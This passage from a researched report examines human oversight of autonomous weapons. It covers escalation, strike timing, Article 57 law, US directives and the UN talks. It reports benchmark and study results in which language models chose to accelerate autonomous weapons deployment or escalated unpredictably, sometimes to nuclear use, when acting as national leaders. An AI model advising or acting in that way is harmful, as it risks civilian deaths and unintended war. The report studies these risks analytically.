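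Language models can resolve this dilemma differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' choices in such games, includes a scenario where a defense minister must either limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. A single scenario shows little about either model, but a minister who asked both for advice might get different answers.

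The game also assumes that removing the person brings an advantage. That is plausible for a ship with four seconds to respond, but less so for a staff planning tomorrow's strikes. The Cipher Brief's numbers come from computer security, where attackers now often exploit newly published software flaws within days. The piece concedes that the argument is harder to make for lethal weapons.

### Accidental escalation

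When two automated forces meet, one side's system can treat the other's mistake as an attack. If each side answered a shot within five seconds, they could exchange 60 shots in five minutes, about as long as the *Gettysburg*'s battle watch captain took to order a cease-fire. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads to unintended escalation.

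Speed may also affect leaders' decisions before any machine makes an error. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a state has a reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons sooner if it fears losing a conventional war quickly. But it allows that autonomous systems could give leaders more time and so make nuclear escalation less likely.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas. In the wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as the game of chicken would predict. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

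RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. A wargame's designers also decide how its machines behave, so the result depends partly on their assumptions.

In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models made decisions as the leaders of invented countries. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and they were choosing national policy rather than controlling weapons in a fight that lasts seconds. The results therefore apply more to AI advisers to governments than to two air-defense systems that misread each other.

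### Whether the faster side wins

The race to remove the human makes sense only if faster decisions usually win. Russia's air war is a partial test because its weapons differ greatly in speed. The next table uses July 2026 figures from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Weapon | Launched | Intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
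| Long-range drones | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |
| Cruise missiles | 253 | 68% | about 80 |
| Ballistic missiles | 123 | 28% | about 90 |

Ukraine stopped a smaller share of the faster weapons, and a raid in late November 2026 showed a similar pattern among drones. Defenders stopped 52 of 76 jet-powered Shaheds (68 percent) and 35 of the other 37 drones (95 percent), based on preliminary figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 87 of 113 Russian drones*.

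But these figures measure the speed of the weapons, not how quickly the attacker made decisions. A fast missile gives the defender less time to respond, however long the attacker took to plan the strike. Speed is also not the only reason for the low interception rate of ballistic missiles, since Ukraine was short of Patriot interceptors and Russia had made the missiles' final approach steeper.

The number of weapons launched also mattered. Drones made up almost four-fifths of the weapons that got through in July, but they caused only 28 percent of the destruction because missiles carry more explosive. Numbers alone did not decide the outcome either. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine improved its interception rate in May 2026 even as Russia launched 7,717 drones and missiles.

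Range can make a quick decision nearly useless. Suppose two forces approach each other at a combined 15 metres per second, and one can hit targets at 100 km but the other only at 50 km. The first can fire for almost an hour before the second can reply, so the second gains little by deciding a minute sooner. Distance also matters in Ukraine. Anokhin lists closeness to the front or the border first among the reasons Shaheds have become more effective. Short flights leave defenders less time and make routes easier to plan.

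Concealment can also defeat a fast defender, because nobody can engage an object they have not detected. On March 1, 2026, a jet-powered Shahed drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. A US Army investigation found that the drone had evaded defense systems, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Its speed may also have helped, so the attack does not show the effect of concealment alone.

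Decoys can cause an attacker who acts quickly to waste strikes. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes a video of a Russian strike on what looked like a Patriot battery. On a second look, Russian military bloggers noticed interceptors apparently made of wood and a man calmly driving a tow truck to the destroyed radar. The article contrasts Ukraine's use of decoys with US practice, which relies mainly on moving air-defense units before the enemy can strike them.

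CSIS attributes Russia's success with the Geran to its ability to change a weapon within weeks of seeing how it performs. A 16-element antenna appeared by March 2025, and a version with a new layout followed three months later. Other changes took longer. The modem that Russia taped to a drone in late 2023 did not become standard equipment until early 2025. Even so, CSIS thinks Russia was adapting faster than the United States is currently organized to. That pace depended on engineers working over months rather than on how quickly operators approved shots.

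## Where in the timeline human oversight belongs

People can oversee a weapon long before an attack, during it, or afterwards. People who decide early usually have time to think but don't know who will be in front of the weapon. Waiting may let them see the target but leave them only seconds to judge it. Writers on military AI disagree about which moment matters most, and neither the law of war nor US policy settles the question.

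### What a person can know and change at each stage

Suppose a loitering munition searches a valley for rocket launchers. During design and testing, its engineers can change almost anything about it, including what the software classifies as a launcher and whether the weapon has an abort command. They know how well it performs on average, but only in the conditions they have tested. If it makes no wrong identification in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Even then, the software may misidentify a type of farm truck that the testers left out.

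Lawyers can also stop a weapon at this stage. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the United States does such reviews under its own rules. These legal reviews may become quicker. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026 allows 10 days for the legal review of a counter-drone weapon once the lawyers have the information they need. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicate work, but someone has to judge whether a software update is a material change.

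Rules of engagement are orders governing when and against what troops may use force. The commanders and lawyers who write them know the aims of the war and how much risk to civilians their government accepts. They can forbid attacks near villages or require an operator to approve each one, but they cannot know in advance which truck will be near which village.

The staff who plan the mission know more about the place. If they learn that farmers use the valley road at dawn, they can send the munition at noon, shorten its search or choose another weapon. But their information may be out of date, as it was for the school in Minab.

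At activation, the commander has the latest reports and can still decide not to send the munition. US policy requires people who authorize, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). But they may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

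During the engagement, an operator with a working video link can see the truck the munition has found and the bus behind it. The operator can approve the attack, refuse it or wait, but it is too late to correct the software.

The more time passes after a human last looks at the scene, the more it can change. For example, civilians might arrive in the blast area at random, on average twice an hour.

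| Last human look at the target area | Chance that a civilian has arrived since |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds before impact | 1% |
| 5 minutes before | 15% |
| 15 minutes before | 39% |
| 1 hour before | 86% |

The first row matches the earlier example of a drone whose operator commits at 500 metres. A late check is therefore very valuable if the operator uses it well, but people with only seconds to check a machine often defer to it.

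People who review a strike afterwards can have the most information, including recordings, wreckage and witnesses. They can withdraw a faulty weapon, change a rule or punish negligence, but they cannot undo the strike. Delay does harm here too. If a force makes 100 strikes a day and a review takes two months, it will make about 6,000 more strikes before it learns the result.

### Approval of each engagement

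Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human approval of each lethal engagement with a case in which his own approval was wrong. In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

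He accepts that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting it decide. In his view, close combat depends on judging what people intend, and more data will not give software that ability. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and software can only compare the image with patterns it has learned.

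His story supports keeping a person responsible more than it supports trusting human accuracy. He was wrong despite having good sources and elite troops. A machine given the same reports might have made the same mistake, but then nobody on that ridge could have said the decision was theirs.

Ramos also allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. Many of the decisions for which individual approval is least practical arise in these settings. The concession may be too generous, however, because the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg crews all fired at aircraft that their sensors had easily detected but that they failed to identify correctly. An uncluttered sky does not make identification much easier. His argument for individual approval is strongest on the ground, where attackers on foot can take minutes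 to arrive.

### Control in the design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, reaches almost the opposite conclusion in an article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that last-second human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They judge it by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress.

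He gives a similar answer to the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model. If a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive operational data, a hurried operator would probably fail too. He would have people decide in advance how much risk of civilian harm to accept in order to miss fewer threats, the choice that K represents in the earlier cost model. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing single shots.

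Part of this argument assumes that the operator has no information the system lacks, in which case a human check adds little. But the captain of the Gettysburg knew that friendly jets were out hunting drones, while his ship's displays labeled the two aircraft "unknown". The machine is not clearly better in unfamiliar situations either. A person who doesn't understand a situation can hold fire, but a machine can do so only if its designers have made it able to detect situations it can't handle.

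Watching for systemic failure also requires enough engagements to reveal a pattern. Suppose a healthy system attacks the wrong target 1 percent of the time and a faulty one 10 percent of the time, and operators shut the system down after two wrong attacks. Over 20 engagements, they would shut down a healthy system about 2 percent of the time and a faulty one 61 percent of the time. Over 11 engagements, the number the Patriots had in the 2003 campaign, they would shut down the faulty one only 30 percent of the time. They would also need to learn of each error promptly, and the system would have made two irreversible mistakes before they shut it down. Monitoring is more useful when a system fires hundreds of times, or when operators can detect a fault before the system fires.

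It is also unclear how well the Pentagon does the design work that Santoro's answer depends on. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

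Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February, and the auditors doubted it would fill the rest. Outsiders have little chance to check the work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies its review process to specific weapons.

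AI could also help with oversight. Santoro wants monitors to have assistive technology, and Ramos would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions. After Minab, Central Command gained a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A second program can check a target in less time than a person needs to read the screen, and it could hold fire for human review only when its result differed from the first program's. If the results differed for 5 percent of targets, a person who can judge six cases a minute could cover 120 attacks a minute.

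This works only if the second program uses different evidence, since otherwise both might overlook the same bus.

### Commanding and handling machines

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that people should aim to control such machines closely. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer the military idea of command, which in Australian doctrine combines responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

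One model for human oversight is mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander explains an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Applied to machines, this would mean that humans make their main decision when planning and giving orders, and supervise each action less.

Mission command works because subordinates can depart from a plan to serve its purpose. A lieutenant ordered to stop trucks on a road so that ammunition doesn't reach the front would let a truck full of wounded civilians pass. A munition programmed to attack trucks would have to infer the same exception. If it can't, the commander has only given it a list of conditions, and the arrangement is still pre-delegation.

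Hepworth and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. Accountability is harder still, because an army can court-martial a lieutenant who abuses the freedom that mission command gives, but it can't court-martial a munition. The commander would have to answer for choices that the model encourages commanders to leave to the machine.

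Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests the relationship between a handler and a working dog as a humbler model. The handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning but can learn how it behaves, and remains responsible for the results of its work. Wood offers the comparison as a starting point and thinks people should eventually treat these AI systems as collaborators.

He distinguishes trust in a machine's performance from moral trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles may take no account of the civilians beside them. Another may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are near. Which one is more trustworthy depends on the kind of trust meant, and can change with the mission. A unit fighting another army may trust a lethal drone that peacekeepers would not.

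The dog-handler model is a useful guide to training, but a software update can change a weapon's behavior overnight, so that what the handler has learned may no longer apply. Unlike dogs, thousands of munitions can also share one fault. A dog handler usually stays close enough to call the dog back, whereas a drone operator may lose the radio link. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A force that adopted the model would at least have to retrain its handlers after every major update and limit how many machines each one supervised.

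### When nobody has time to approve

The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues against human review mainly in cyber defense, where many actions are reversible. A program that wrongly disconnects an office computer can reconnect it a few minutes later.

US doctrine nevertheless allows for the same reasoning about weapons. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

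Whether speed justifies removing human approval depends on who set the deadline. A ship's crew with four seconds to stop a missile did not choose that deadline, and it is too short for any useful approval. A headquarters that reviews 1,000 targets in a few days is short of time largely because its own commanders or government wanted 1,000 strikes.

Even on the ship, people remain part of the decision without approving each shot. Someone chose the conditions for automatic fire, and someone switched it on that night. They had more than four seconds to decide and can answer for their choices.

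### The moral objection to killing by prior authorization

Many critics object even to accurate autonomous weapons because they believe that killing a person requires a judgment about that particular person, which nobody can make in advance. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for the resulting deaths.

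Suppose a commander authorizes a munition to attack armed men in a valley without considering the shepherd who carries a rifle to ward off wolves, or the fighter who is about to surrender. Better software might recognize both. On this view, even a correct attack on a third man would still lack something, because no person had decided that he should die.

The usual reply is that a rushed approval is not a judgment about a person either. According to Layton, reviewers in Gaza often spent only 20 seconds on a recommendation. That is too little time to learn much about someone's life or conduct. Santoro also argues that intuition under stress and fatigue is unreliable for life-and-death decisions. Armies have also long fired artillery at coordinates without seeing who was there, so the objection may rule out much of ordinary warfare.

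Critics can answer that an officer who orders artillery fire has at least chosen that place at that moment, usually because of a report about who is there. With the munition in the valley, the commander may not know which people it will find.

The point about rushed approval is harder to answer, but it doesn't justify authorizing the attack earlier. If neither the early authorization nor the hurried approval includes a judgment about the person being attacked, a critic can conclude that forces should not attack people under either one. Someone who defends such attacks has to argue that combatants are not owed an individual judgment, or that something outweighs that duty. Immediate self-defense could plausibly outweigh it when attackers are about to overrun a position, but it is a weaker reason for sending out a munition to search for people.

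None of this counts against shooting down a missile, unless the "missile" turns out to be an airliner.

### The law before and after the commit point

The law of war requires distinction, meaning forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. It also requires proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

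Article 57 of Additional Protocol I turns these principles into duties for people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods. The article also requires cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

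Article 57 doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but proportionality is hard to judge long before an attack. A bridge may be worth destroying while an armored column is about to cross it, but destroying it may achieve little an hour later. Software may be able to count the people nearby, but the military advantage depends on a plan that keeps changing. A commander who authorizes an attack in advance should therefore let the authorization expire when the reasons for it no longer apply.

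The text doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, an operator with a veto has the duty during the countdown, but nobody has it once a munition without a radio link is launched. Legal compliance then depends more on the earlier verification and choice of weapon.

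It is also unclear to whom an error has to "become apparent". The munition's camera might record a school bus while nobody is watching and the software looks only for launchers. On a literal reading, the error has not become apparent to anyone, but that reading would reward a commander for not looking. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A court that read it more strictly would therefore consider whether the commander could feasibly have kept someone watching, or sent a munition that recognizes buses. No court seems to have decided the question.

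After the commit point, nobody can cancel a shot, so the law does not require anyone to do so. But one attack may involve many weapons. If someone recognizes that the target is a school when the first missile can no longer be recalled, that person must try to stop the second, and the force must hold the missiles it has not yet fired.

Before launch, a commander must also take account of the period when nobody can intervene. The commander may know that jamming usually cuts the link over the last 500 metres, leaving the operator unable to cancel during the last 17 seconds. If people often cross the road there, the commander has to consider another weapon, route or time. Article 57 doesn't oblige a state to buy munitions with abort commands, but a unit that has them must consider using them where that is feasible.

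What counts as "feasible" under Article 57 depends partly on military circumstances, so the captain of a ship under attack need not wait for certainty. For operations at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers usually read as a slightly less demanding standard. These duties protect civilians, not a force's own aircrew, so a rule for human oversight could satisfy Article 57 completely and still fail to prevent a shootdown like the Gettysburg's.

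### What US policy requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify when people must exercise that judgment. Santoro therefore considers control at the design stage compatible with the directive, although he thinks the directive has in practice encouraged forces to rely on human override at the last moment.

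US allies use similarly open wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, which also requires clear human responsibility. A crew could comply with any of these phrases under a consent rule, and perhaps under a veto or pre-delegation too.

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. No updated text appears to have become public by late November, so we cannot say what has changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have released the update. The January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

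The White House memorandum calls for the update to ensure that forces adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but this instruction does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition fits supervising a working system better than approving each attack beforehand, but the memorandum doesn't forbid either. It also requires annual reviews, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

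In his letter, Senator Gallego warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and that the host country might then restrict US bases or overflight. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets.

That last category has mostly fallen outside the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change". CSIS makes the related argument that the software connecting a kill chain is itself a weapon system. The outdated record behind the Minab strike is a reason for oversight at this stage.

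Companies that supply AI models have also tried to set limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to disable or degrade AI that troops depend on. This protects troops from a supplier cutting them off during a battle, but it also removes one of the few checks on design that the military doesn't control.

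### The UN weapons talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase allows the form of oversight to vary with the situation, but makes violations harder to identify.

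The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays Reuters' report that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

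The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would protect the decision at activation, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding whether to activate it. Banning weapons that target people would meet the moral objection without preventing ships from shooting down missiles automatically. The Red Cross also pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

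China has supported a ban, but with a very narrow definition of the weapons it would cover. Its 2018 position paper for the talks described them as having, among other features, no human involvement during the whole task and no way of being stopped once started. Under that definition, any weapon with an abort command would fall outside the ban. Hepworth and colleagues call China's criteria technologically and logically implausible.

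In its papers for the talks, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. That position would allow human approval of each engagement, control at the design stage, or anything in between.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as other groups of countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of Russia, China or the United States, but the treaty would not bind those countries unless they joined.
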